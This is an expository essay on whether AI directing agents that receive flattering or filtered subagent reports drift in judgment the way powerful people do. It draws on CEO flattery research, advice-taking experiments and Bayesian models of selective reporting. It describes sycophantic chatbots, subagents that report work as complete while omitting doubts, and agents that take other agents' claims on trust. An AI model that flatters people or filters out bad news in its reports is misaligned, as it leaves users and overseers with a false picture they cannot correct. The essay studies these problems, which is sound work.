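# Deferential and Filtered Feedback: Whether AI Agents Drift as Powerful People Do

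## Deferential and filtered feedback, and why a fixed model could be affected

People with power tend to hear fewer objections and more praise than others, and psychologists have offered this as one reason power changes how people judge and act. AI agents are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks over many steps, and some of them direct other agents and work from their reports. If those reports leave out doubts and bad news, the directing agent may also come to judge and act differently, even though the underlying model hasn't changed.

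Suppose a company asks a *directing agent*, which assigns work to other agents and receives their reports, to rebuild its billing software. Over a day it gives one task to each of forty *subagents*. By evening it has received a few hundred messages: completed tasks, passing tests, and an approval about every hour from the manager who started the job. One subagent was unsure how the new code should round foreign currencies, chose a method that passed the tests, and reported the task complete. Another noticed that no test covers refunds, but the report form had no place to say so. Every message the directing agent has read is positive, and it must now decide whether to move customers to the new software.

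An executive about to launch a product can be in a similar position, even if every slide they see is accurate. The sales team reports the strong quarter but not the angry customers. An engineer who thinks the launch is six months early tells a colleague privately and keeps quiet in the meeting.

The billing project is made up, but people already run agents this way. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes a set-up, begun in late August 2026, with one orchestrating agent per software project. That agent builds nothing itself; it opens a separate thread for each piece of work and coordinates them. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, kept hundreds of worker agents building a web browser for close to a week, and that they wrote over a million lines of code. In *Agents that Matter*, a 2026 paper on multi-agent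 systems, the lead agent has no tools for acting on its environment, so it knows about the work only what its workers tell it. It plans, reads their findings, decides when they have found enough, and writes the final answer.

### Power, feedback and discounting

*Power* here means control over what others get or may do, which gives them a reason to please whoever has it. This is close to the usual definition in social psychology. *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues) describes power as asymmetric control over valuable resources and outcomes. *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power* (Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008) adds the capacity to punish.

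A directing agent has at least some of this. It decides who gets which task and can stop work or reject a result. It is less obvious that a subagent has any reason to please it, since a subagent has no salary or promotion to lose. Explicit penalties do seem to affect models, though. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had six models play a public goods game, in which players choose whether to contribute to a common pot, and gave one player a manager's authority over the rest. Grok's rate of cooperation rose from 16% to 100% once a manager could punish it. A coding subagent usually faces no such penalty, so if it is agreeable, something else may be the cause.

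*Deferential feedback* agrees with or praises the receiver more than the facts warrant. The manager's hourly approval is an example if the manager never opened the code. Language models can also produce it through *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter whoever it is answering, even when it could give a more accurate answer.

With *filtered feedback*, every report may be true, but somebody or something has removed objections and bad news before it arrives. The currency subagent completed its task, and its report was correct but incomplete.

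Honest mistakes are different from deference and filtering, although they can look the same to a supervisor. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), worker agents translate programs from one programming language to another and end each attempt with one of five status words, such as DONE or BLOCKED. The rest of the system sees only this word, which reflects what the worker believes and may be wrong, so the designers added a separate check of the output. A worker that wrongly believes it has finished is neither flattering anyone nor withholding anything. But a one-word status can also filter feedback, because it leaves the worker no way to report that it has finished but has doubts.

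*Discounting* means giving too little weight to advice or objections that do arrive. Deference and filtering happen before a message reaches the receiver, whereas discounting happens in the receiver. Galinsky and colleagues make the same distinction for powerful people, who encounter some forms of influence less often and also take in less of the influence they do encounter. Discounting can even protect them a little, since they tend to discount praise as well, according to *Poisoned Praise*, a study of how people with power respond to compliments.

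If the refund warning never reached the directing agent, a better report form might have solved the problem, but if the agent received the warning and dismissed it, more warnings of the same kind would probably do little. Someone who sees only the final decision can't tell which happened.

### Fixed weights and a changing context

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The calculation uses a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights*, which its developer sets during training. The weights normally don't change while people use the model, which is what *fixed weights* means. An agent is a language model plus software that carries out what the model writes. For example, when the model writes a command to run a test, the software runs the test and adds the result to the model's text.

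The model's *context* is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, including its instructions, messages from users and subagents, tool results, and its own earlier words. A question is only part of this input, so the same weights can give different answers to the same question. If the manager asks at nine in the morning whether the billing software is ready, the context holds little beyond the assignment. By six in the evening, it also holds a few hundred cheerful messages, but the model's weights haven't changed.

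Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, turn this into a measurement. They ask a model a question, have it debate, read or do research, and then ask again; every model they tested changed some of its answers. In their notation, the model's choice of action moves from p(a | x, ∅) to p(a | x, c), where x is the question, c is the accumulated context, and ∅ stands for an empty one. *Drift*, as the word is used here, is the difference between the two:

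p(action | question) compared with p(action | question, context)

Engineers often use "drift" more loosely, for an agent that loses track of its job. Lin writes that Cursor's agents still needed periodic fresh starts "to combat drift and tunnel vision". A fresh start clears the context but doesn't change the weights, so some of the problem presumably came from the context.

Drift in the narrower sense isn't automatically a fault. Forty true reports of passing tests are evidence that the software works, and a model that ignored them would judge the software poorly. Suppose, using invented figures, that the directing agent would move the customers over with probability 0.6 if it knew only the assignment, and with probability 0.9 after reading the reports it actually received. The drift is 0.3. Suppose also that the probability would have been 0.3 if the reports had included the two missing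 doubts. The effect of the filtering is then the difference between 0.9 and 0.3, which is twice the drift and can't be measured by comparison with an empty context. An experiment can measure it by keeping the question and the rest of the context the same and removing only the objections.

*Drift No More?* (2025) approaches the problem of a standard differently, by comparing the model with a reference model that reads the same conversation. At each turn t it measures how far apart their outputs are:

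D_t = D_KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

Here q_t is the probability distribution over the tested model's outputs, and p_t is the reference model's. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero when they are identical. In those experiments, the divergence did not keep growing as the conversation got longer, which is evidence against the idea that drift must worsen as the context grows. However, the method could miss drift caused by filtered feedback, because a reference model that reads the same one-sided reports may go wrong in the same direction, which would leave D_t small.

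### Which effects of power could carry over to a model

Power might change a person by several routes, and most of them fit a language model badly.

Some of the ways power changes people are bodily. Keltner and colleagues cite studies in which changes in a person's power accompanied changes in cortisol, a stress hormone, and in testosterone. In a study described in the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, researchers took saliva samples from 206 people and told half of them that they would be the boss of a group task, to test whether testosterone made people more prone to the corrupting effects of power. A language model has no hormones, so power can't affect it this way.

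Deference may also form a lasting habit, so that a person who gets their own way for years goes on expecting it long after forgetting the particular meetings. A model with fixed weights can't form habits in the same way, because it doesn't store its experiences in its weights during use. Notes and summaries can partly substitute. An agent can keep notes, and when its context fills up, software can replace the long record with a shorter summary, a process engineers call *compaction*. Any one-sidedness in the record may survive into the summary. User approval can also affect the weights of a later model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) points out that developers optimise models towards what users like, and users like flattery. But that change happens through training, and the question about fixed weights is what happens without further training.

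Power also makes people less dependent on others. Someone who controls a budget risks little by annoying the people who need money from it. The parallel with a directing agent is weak here and may even be reversed, because an agent that cannot inspect the work itself depends on its subagents for nearly all its information.

The remaining possibility is altered feedback, which can affect a model with fixed weights because it requires only a changed input. Subagents' reports and users' approvals are part of the model's context, which affects its output. There is some evidence that feedback affects people even when their power stays the same. Oc, Bashshur and Moore (2015), in *Speaking truth to power*, gave every participant the same control over a pot of points and varied only the ratings from simulated subordinates. Participants who got favourable ratings whatever they did took more for themselves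 over time.

A model may not respond the same way. Oc and colleagues found that guilt, which criticism raised and praise lowered, accounted for part of the effect in people, and it is unknown whether a model has anything that plays the same role. But a model could come to respond similarly by inference alone. If forty reports mention no problem, it may naturally conclude that there probably isn't one.

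An agent's job title is also text in its context, so it could affect the agent's behavior separately from the feedback. Oc and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people took more than an equal share simply because they had been named leader. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) looks for effects of unequal status in models, including authority bias, the tendency to find the same argument more persuasive when a higher-status speaker makes it. If an agent with the title "lead" behaves badly after a day of praise, the title might be the cause, so an experimenter has to keep the title constant and change only the feedback.

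### From a missing objection to a changed decision

Power and deferential feedback often go together, but either can occur without the other. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, describes users who asked permission for everyday decisions and wrote things like "you know better than me", although many of them still sometimes corrected the assistant's mistakes. An assistant in such a conversation has only the power over the user that the user gives it, but its context still fills with deference.

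Flattery can also affect people who have no power. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in all, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that advice from a measurably sycophantic baseline model still made people more accurate on average on questions with a right answer. This may mean that a flattering tone does limited harm as long as it comes with useful information. Both studies examined how models affect people, and a model may react differently to flattery from people or other models.

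An agent with power can also receive frank reports. In the later version of Cursor's system, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*, the top planner does no coding and hands out all the work. Each worker sends back a single report when it finishes, and the designers wanted that report to contain "notes, concerns, deviations, findings, thoughts, and feedback" as well as the result. Lin doesn't say how often workers used it to raise a concern. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) describes a system in which the directing agent can order a further check when a report reveals a gap or a disputed claim. These designs allow subagents to object, but they don't show that subagents will do so.

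Whether an agent drifts as a powerful person might therefore comes down to three links:

1. Do objections get lost before they reach the agent?
2. Does their absence shift its judgment?
3. Does its conduct follow?

Nobody seems to have traced the whole path from a subagent's lost objection to a directing agent's decision, so the evidence for each step has to come from separate experiments, some on people and some on models.

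A break anywhere in the chain would stop the effect. Lost objections matter much less, for instance, if the agent checks for itself. In the billing case, the directing agent could open the test suite and find that no test covers refunds. But agents don't always check, and *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a catalogue of failures in teams of agents, includes agents that never re-check a counterpart's claim and agents that treat another agent's report of evidence as the evidence.

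Judgment and conduct need separate tests because one can change without the other. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its actions after doing web research. A directing agent might keep describing the new billing system as risky but move the customers over anyway.

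## What flattery and silence do to powerful people

Chief executives who receive a lot of flattery tend to overrate themselves and stick with a failing strategy longer. The main evidence is *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011), which measured flattery, self-assessment and later decisions in the same group of executives. It traces more of how altered feedback changes behavior than most research on people does, but it covers flattery, not silence.

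### Praise at the top of large companies

In January 2001, Park and colleagues sent questionnaires to the CEOs of 1,350 American companies with sales of more than $100 million and received 451 usable responses. They also surveyed board members and managers who dealt with these CEOs, and 3,135 replied. One question asked how often in the past year the respondent had complimented the CEO "in a way that slightly exaggerates" the CEO's insight on a strategic issue. The average was 3.64 times. Respondents also admitted to voicing agreement they didn't fully feel, 3.31 times on average.

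To measure overconfidence, the researchers asked each executive to compare their own strategic judgment and leadership with those of other CEOs. They then asked the colleagues the same questions about the executive and took the difference between the two sets of ratings. To measure strategic change, they looked for changes at the company over the next two years, such as shifts in spending on advertising, research and equipment, or moves into different markets.

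Flattery had a correlation of 0.24 with overconfidence and −0.29 with strategic change. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Both correlations are modest, with flattery alone accounting for about 6% of the variation in overconfidence and 8% of the variation in strategic change. The consequences for an executive could still be serious. The researchers estimated that when a company was doing badly, raising flattery from average to one standard deviation above average eventually made the CEO's dismissal 64% more likely.

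The results held when the researchers controlled for narcissism and, in the 313 cases with data, for the executive's overconfidence a year earlier. These controls matter because flattery was not randomly assigned, and vain executives may attract more of it. Colleagues also did not flatter CEOs more when they privately thought them weak, since their confidential ratings of a CEO's ability had almost no relation to how much they flattered that CEO.

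The researchers' explanation is that flattery inflates executives' opinion of themselves, which makes them slower to blame their own strategy when results are poor. Overconfidence also had a correlation of −0.26 with strategic change, but by a rough calculation from the three correlations, inflated self-ratings account for only about a sixth of the link between flattery and strategic change. The true share may well be higher, because the calculation leaves out the study's controls and the fact that overconfidence mattered more in poorly performing companies. Still, a simpler explanation is possible. An executive who keeps hearing agreement with the strategy may conclude that it is good, without thinking any better of themselves.

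Flattered executives seem to have kept their strategies even though bad news was reaching them. To check whether nobody had told these executives about the problems, Park and coauthors counted how often colleagues had given the CEO negative information on topics such as performance, competitors and the execution of the strategy. The counts had no significant relation to flattery, and flattery's effect on strategy remained after the researchers controlled for them.

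A count of messages doesn't show how blunt they were, though, and flattery and silence can overlap. The study's measure of flattery could include someone who praised one part of a strategy and kept quiet about a part they disliked. One manager described congratulating a CEO on leading a company through a difficult period. Industry conditions had been improving, which could have been the main reason for the recovery, "but I didn't mention that".

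*Poisoned Praise* gives evidence that people with power tend to discount compliments. Flattery worked in the CEO study anyway, perhaps because most of the potential flatterers were directors and managers at other companies, and only a small minority were subordinates. An executive might see through a compliment from someone whose bonus they set but believe the same compliment from a fellow board member. These outsiders often had something to gain too, since a well-connected CEO can recommend people for board seats. Executives with more of these connections received more flattery, especially from people with fewer connections of their own.

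Repetition probably makes flattery more persuasive too. Park and colleagues cite research showing that people examine a message less critically once they have heard it from several sources, and overestimate how representative those sources are. A CEO who hears the same compliment from five directors may take it for the general opinion, even though other directors disagree and have kept quiet.

Executives also partly choose whom they hear from, so they can end up with one-sided information even when no one below them holds anything back. McDonald and Westphal (2003) argued that CEOs whose companies are doing badly may turn more to friends and to executives with similar backgrounds, and less to acquaintances and people unlike themselves. In the flattery study, CEOs who sought advice from people who were not their friends were somewhat more likely to change strategy.

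### Why an honest subordinate might agree with the boss

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that when a firm has to rely on a supervisor's opinion to judge employees' work, an ordinary attempt to get them to work hard can also give them an incentive to tell the supervisor what the supervisor expects to hear. Employees don't have to be timid or dishonest to respond to that incentive.

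*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model. A boss wants to know some quantity X, such as how many months of work a product still needs. The boss has a rough estimate, B, and an employee can produce a better one, S, but only by working at it. If nobody will ever find out the true value of X, the boss can't reward the employee for being right, only for being close to B.

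To see what this does, suppose the employee reports a number r and loses pay in proportion to (r − B)². The report that loses least on average is the employee's best guess of B, given everything they know:

r = E[B | what the employee knows]

Paying an employee for matching the boss's estimate works well if the employee has no idea what the boss thinks. The boss's estimate is a noisy reading of the truth, so the best way to guess it is to study the question carefully and report the result. But suppose an engineer has worked out that ten months of work remain, and then hears the boss say four. The engineer now earns the most by reporting four. If the engineer has only heard a rumor about the boss's view, it pays to report something in between. The engineer also gains more by spending the afternoon finding out what the boss thinks than by checking the estimate again.

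Prendergast concluded that a firm may sometimes do better without any incentive pay, because weaker incentives leave workers freer to be honest. He also expected firms with this problem to centralize more decisions.

An Overcoming Bias post points out that the model implies a boss in this position should hide their opinion until the last possible moment and discourage employees from comparing notes. But bosses with yes-men usually do the reverse and make their views plain. The post suggests that they may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Either way, the motive lies partly with the boss, which the original model leaves out.

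A model like this can show that conformity is a sensible response to certain rewards, but not how common conformity is. It also suggests that the problem should shrink when the true answer comes out later, because the boss can then reward accuracy and agreement loses its value. An engineer who knows that everyone will see the actual finishing date has less reason to say four.

### What people with power do with advice

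Even frank advice has to get past the person receiving it. Psychologists usually study this with a simple task. A participant estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight the participant puts on the advice is

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses that a jar holds $20 in coins, hears $30 from an advisor and settles on $22 has given the advice a weight of 0.2. When both people are about equally well informed, a weight of 0.5 is a good rule, because averaging lets some of their errors cancel out. Most people give advice much less weight than that, whether or not they have power.

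*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison, et al., 2011) predicted that power would make people less likely to take advice, because it would raise their confidence in their own judgment, and tested this in four studies. The paper acknowledged that power could have the opposite effect, because people with power are often better at picking out information that serves their goals, and good advice serves the goal of being right.

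In the only one of these studies set in real workplaces, 208 people, most of them still in full-time jobs and about to start business school, reported how much power they had at work. Coworkers then rated how willing each person was to reconsider decisions. The raw correlation between power and taking advice was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. After controlling for gender, time spent working together and general leadership ratings, the researchers found a clearer but still small relationship (standardized coefficient of −0.12), which higher confidence appeared to explain. The researchers left out ratings from subordinates and supervisors, so the result describes only how people treat their peers. In the next study, 63 students estimated university tuition fees, and those who said they generally had more power in their relationships gave less weight to another student's answers.

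Neither of these studies can show that power caused the difference, so in the other two, researchers tried to make participants feel powerful. In one, 254 adults estimated the value of coins in three jars. Each then spent about two minutes writing about a time they had power over others, a time others had power over them, or recent meals. They then saw another person's estimates. Those who had recalled having power gave this advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had recalled lacking it and 0.26 for the meal group. Those who had recalled having power were also more confident in the estimates they had made before the writing exercise, although these were no more accurate than the other groups'.

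The fourth study used real advice of varying quality to test whether ignoring it did any harm. Participants who had written about having power ended up an average of $10,015 away from the true tuition fees, compared with $8,748 for the others. See and colleagues describe this as a significant loss of accuracy, but the difference had a p-value of 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Always averaging their guesses with the advice would have reduced the powerful group's error by $1,542 and the other group's by $498, a significant difference (p = 0.013). The study is therefore stronger evidence that feeling powerful makes people waste useful advice than that it makes their final answers worse.

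*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) found that people with power discounted advice from experts too. The study used a similar writing exercise, and some experiments told participants how good the advisor was. The stronger advisor had either practised with feedback or scored in the top 5% at the task, while the weaker one had no practice or an average score. This table gives the percentage of judgments in which participants ignored the advice completely.

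| Participants in Tost and colleagues | Weaker advisor | Stronger advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, recalled lacking power | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| Experiment 2, recalled having power | 67.7% | 75.5% |
| Experiment 3, recalled lacking power | 31.0% | 6.7% |
| Experiment 3, recalled having power | 53.3% | 56.0% |
| Experiment 4, recalled having power, expected to compete with the advisor | 37.0% | 38.7% |
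| Experiment 4, recalled having power, expected to cooperate with the advisor | 36% | 15.1% |

Tost and colleagues offer rivalry as the explanation. In the third experiment, people who had recalled having power felt more competitive when they faced an expert, and those who felt more competitive were more confident and took less advice. The last experiment tested this by telling each participant that they would later either compete or cooperate with their advisor. Those who expected to cooperate listened to experts far more. The experiment had no group without either expectation, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from cooperation making people more open to advice and how much from competition making them less open.

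These effects are large enough to call for caution. In the second experiment, which also used jars of coins, the weight on advice was 0.14 for people who had recalled having power and 0.63 for people who had recalled lacking it. The gap in the coin-jar study by See and colleagues was less than a fifth as large. Gino, one of the three researchers, has also faced allegations about her data. The Atlantic has reported on a blog post whose writers believed that many of her papers, "perhaps dozens", contained fake data, which she has denied fabricating. Such a general allegation doesn't show that anything is wrong with the advice experiments, but it does make the smaller effects a safer guide.

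Both sets of experiments are also weak because they rely on a few minutes of writing. Recalling an afternoon in charge of a younger cousin is very different from running a company for ten years. Researchers usually check the exercise by asking participants how powerful they felt in the episode they described. The answers confirm that participants followed the instructions, but they are little evidence that the feeling lasted into the next task. The workplace survey didn't depend on a writing exercise, and its effect was the weakest of all. That may be because many other things influence people in ordinary jobs, or because the writing exercise exaggerates the effects of power.

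### Power as responsibility

Power doesn't always make people less attentive. Sturm and Antonakis (2014) note in their critical review, *Interpersonal Power*, that power usually brings a sense of entitlement but that its consequences aren't predictably negative. In an experiment by Overbeck and Park, participants played professors or students and exchanged emails about a meeting, and the "professors" later remembered more of the details. MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, mentions the possible explanation that people in charge feel more responsible for how an exchange goes.

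What someone thinks power is for seems to matter too. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh first identified people who tend to look after others' needs and people who tend to expect a fair return for what they give. When asked to divide work between themselves and someone absent, those who look after others' needs took on more of it, while those who expect a fair return left more to the other person. Neither experiment measured advice taking, but both make it harder to believe that power has one fixed effect on how people treat those below them. Much may depend on what the person wanted before they had power. The University of Melbourne research on power and narcissism also found that power made people feel more entitled, and that the harm was worst among those who wanted power most.

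### Kipnis's scripted workers

A 1972 experiment by David Kipnis comes close to testing whether power changes people only through flattery and silence. If it does, bosses whose subordinates all behave identically should judge them alike. Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers in a simulated company. Half could give raises, dock pay and transfer people, while the others could only persuade. The workers weren't real. Kipnis had scripted their output in advance, so both groups saw the same performance.

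According to MacLellan, the supervisors with formal powers behaved quite differently from those without them. They made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 32. They rated their workers lower, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the less they valued that worker. Only 35% wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79% of the supervisors without powers. They were also much less likely to think the workers made an effort because they wanted to.

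Deferential workers can't have caused any of this, because no worker deferred. By the end, though, the two groups had different histories because they had acted differently. Someone who promises a raise and then sees good work can easily attribute it to the raise rather than to the worker's motivation, while someone who has only asked politely has to suppose that the worker was willing. A neutral observer reading the two records might well reach the same conclusions. So the experiment shows that power can change a person's view of others even when their behavior doesn't change. It doesn't show that the person's character has changed, and Kipnis found no difference in self-esteem between the two groups.

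Kipnis's well-known 1972 finding came from a small sample of 28 students. Four decades later, MacLellan looked for a replication, found none, and ran a small pilot with business and international development students. Supervisors with and without powers showed no obvious difference in how they rated themselves or their workers. But across 28 attempts at influence, supervisors who had powers used them in only one attempt out of sixteen. If the low ratings in 1972 arose because supervisors gave orders and then credited those orders for the work, a group that gave almost none shouldn't show the effect. The pilot is therefore better evidence of how management manners have changed than of whether Kipnis was right.

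### What a changed input could reproduce

Some of these effects depend on information and others on wanting something, and the difference matters for an AI agent with fixed weights. Kipnis's result seems to depend mostly on information. A directing agent's own instructions stay in its context alongside the work that comes back, so even without pride it could credit the instructions and think less of the subagents, much as the supervisors did.

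Repeated agreement could affect AI agents too, since the effect requires only inferring from people's agreement that a view is right. Executives may have kept their strategies because so many people had endorsed them, and an agent could do the same. Only the part of the effect that came from executives' inflated opinion of themselves seems to require a self.

The confidence effect is harder to attribute to flattery or silence, because in the experiments by See and colleagues nobody flattered the participants or hid anything from them. They wrote a few sentences about having power and became surer of guesses they had already made. One explanation the researchers consider is that people learn to associate power with confidence because the powerful people they meet tend to act confidently. A language model trained on human writing may well have learned the same association, in which case merely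 telling an agent that it is in charge could make it surer of itself. Experiments on models would have to test whether it would then also discount objections.

Rivalry with experts carries over less easily to AI agents. According to Tost and colleagues, powerful people resist good advice to protect their standing, so an agent would need to care about its standing, or at least imitate someone who does. Entitlement seems to need a similar motive, and so does the tendency, which Park and colleagues describe, to search one's memory for past successes that confirm a compliment.

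It is unclear whether the effect of ownership carries over to AI agents. All but two of the executives who answered the CEO survey said they felt at least some ownership of their company's strategy, and people tend to overvalue what they regard as theirs. An agent has no career that depends on its plan and may not regard anything as its own. But the plan it wrote in the morning is still in its context in the evening, along with every message that has since agreed with it, which could have a similar effect.

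## How one-sided reports mislead a careful reasoner

A reasoner that has no vanity and makes no arithmetic errors can still become almost certain of something false if it reads one-sided reports and doesn't allow for that.

### How much a report should count

Bayes' rule sets the standard for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, give it in odds form:

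new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 3 to 1 on a claim mean that it is three times as likely to be true as false, or 75% likely. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong the evidence is:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

Suppose the directing agent in the billing project starts with even odds that the new software is ready. A test run would come back clean 90% of the time if the software were ready and 30% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so after a clean run the agent should give odds of 3 to 1 that the software is ready. Even a warm approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 if the manager would have sent it whether or not the software was ready, so it should leave the odds unchanged.

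When someone has selected the reports, it is harder to say what the evidence is. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on Read the Sequences about reasoning from selected facts, uses the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The listener must then work out how likely it is that the coin favors heads.

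Even when the announcement is true, the direction and strength of the evidence depend on how the speaker chose which of the ten flips to mention. If the speaker picked those three flips before tossing the coin, the announcement is 8 to 1 evidence that the coin favors heads. If the speaker always lists every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the same announcement is 16 to 1 evidence that the coin favors tails. If the speaker wanted the coin to look biased towards heads and would have named three heads whenever at least three came up, the announcement is only about 1.4 to 1 evidence for heads, because even the tails-favoring coin gives at least three heads in ten flips about 70% of the time.

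### A reporter that chooses what to pass on

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, wanted to explain why some people become certain of outlandish ideas after long conversations with a chatbot. They simulated a receiver who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and a reporter with access to relevant facts. Each round has four steps:

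1. The receiver states a view, chosen at random in line with their current belief. Someone 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The reporter privately sees two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The reporter passes on one fact. An impartial reporter picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever will most strengthen the view the receiver has just stated.
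4. The receiver updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The sycophantic reporter isn't trying to convince the receiver of anything in particular. If the receiver changes sides, so does the reporter.

Chandra and colleagues started every receiver at even odds and varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100%, running 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted the conversations in which the receiver at some point became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Some reporters could invent facts, while others could only choose among true ones. Some receivers assumed the reporter was impartial, while others knew it might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how sycophantic it was.

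| Reporter in Chandra and colleagues | Receiver | False certainty, compared with an impartial reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Can invent facts | Assumes impartiality | More common at every level of sycophancy, reaching half of conversations at 100% |
| True facts only | Assumes impartiality | Less common than with invention, but still above the impartial rate from 10% sycophancy up |
| Can invent facts | Suspects sycophancy | More common when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic, then declining |
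| True facts only | Suspects sycophancy | More common from 20% sycophancy up |

Bad information alone doesn't account for these results. When the researchers replaced the sycophantic reporter with one that invented facts at random, false certainty was generally less common, because the inventions no longer depended on what the receiver had just said. The exception was a suspicious receiver facing very frequent inventions, which are harder to detect when they are random.

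For receivers who suspected sycophancy, a reporter that selected among true facts was more dangerous than one that invented them. The researchers attribute this to selection being harder to detect. A reporter that invents facts can agree with the receiver every time, which soon looks suspicious, whereas a truthful one sometimes has nothing agreeable to report and so seems more balanced than it is.

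### The same reports, read two ways

In the model by Chandra and colleagues, the receiver's stated view can change from round to round. To make the arithmetic easier to follow, suppose the receiver always favors the same false claim. Each round, the reporter sees two facts and truthfully reports one of them. It picks a fact that supports the claim if there is one, and otherwise picks one that opposes it.

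Because the claim is false, each fact supports it with probability 2/5. Both facts oppose it with probability 3/5 × 3/5 = 0.36, so the reporter can show a supporting fact in the other 64% of rounds.

A naive receiver treats each report as a fact picked at random. Such a fact would support the claim 60% of the time if the claim were true and 40% if it were false, so the receiver counts each supporting report at 1.5 to 1. A receiver who knows the filter considers how often this reporter would have found something supportive to show, which is 84% of the time if the claim were true and 64% if it were false. Support is therefore worth only 0.84/0.64, or 1.31 to 1. The absence of support is worth 0.16/0.36, or 0.44 to 1, which is fairly strong evidence against the claim.

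Over many rounds it is convenient to use the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplying odds then becomes adding. The average change per round is:

naive: 0.64 × ln 1.5 + 0.36 × ln 0.67 ≈ +0.11

knows the filter: 0.64 × ln 1.31 + 0.36 × ln 0.44 ≈ −0.12

At that pace, the naive receiver goes from even odds to 99% confidence in the false claim in about forty rounds. The receiver who knows how the reports are filtered reads the same forty and becomes about 99% sure that the claim is false.

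A receiver who knows only roughly how the filter works may still be misled. One who assumes the reporter filters half the time, when in fact it always does, still moves towards the false claim, though only by about 0.01 per round.

A filter does little harm if the receiver fully understands it. The receiver would move towards the truth more slowly, by only 0.08 per round, if the reporter instead passed on one of its two facts at random. A selective reporter passes on an unfavorable fact only when both facts are unfavorable, so the receiver learns about both from that report, rather than just the one it would learn about from a random reporter.

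The suspicious receivers in the simulations had a harder task because they had to estimate the degree of sycophancy during the conversation, and some were misled by bad luck. But if a receiver starts at even odds and has a correct model of the reporter, probability theory implies that at most about one conversation in 99 can ever bring them to 99% confidence in a false answer. For the suspicious receivers, this limit holds on average across the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. Their extra risk is small next to the naive receivers' 50% in the worst case, so most of the danger comes from having a wrong model of the reporter. Still, Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

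### People who know about the filter

People often fail to correct for a filter even after someone has explained it to them. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every remaining number on their side of 100, but not all of those on the other side. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

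In one round, a participant who had started with 150 and guessed "above" also saw 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the average of all six numbers was 110. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. Participants' mean answer was 119. A comparison group also saw the two hidden numbers, both shown as 70, and their mean answer was 110.

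The figure of 119 combines two kinds of people. Across the versions of the experiment with hidden numbers, 60% of participants were best described as either correcting fully for them or ignoring them completely. Practice with feedback didn't help, but an on-screen prompt to remember the unseen numbers cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many people could make the correction but hadn't thought to. More complicated arithmetic made neglect worse, even when the hidden numbers were no harder to work out. A directing agent handling forty threads of work also has many other things to compute, but whether load affects a model in the same way is an open question.

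Something similar can happen outside the laboratory. Chandra and colleagues mention two chatbot users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which about 1,500 people made choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. The standard chatbot gave them 63% more arguments for the option they leaned towards than against it. After the chat, people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. If they had taken the advice at face value, they should have moved further apart, and 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that they would.

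The paper's explanation fits a receiver who knows how the reports are filtered. Under this explanation, people who expect a chatbot to be slanted can allow for it, and are misled only when the slant is stronger than they are used to. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot did weaken the convergence, and people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. But the conversations lasted only a few minutes, and more than a third of the considerations the standard chatbot raised went against the user's leaning. A directing agent whose report form has no space for doubts might see no opposing considerations.

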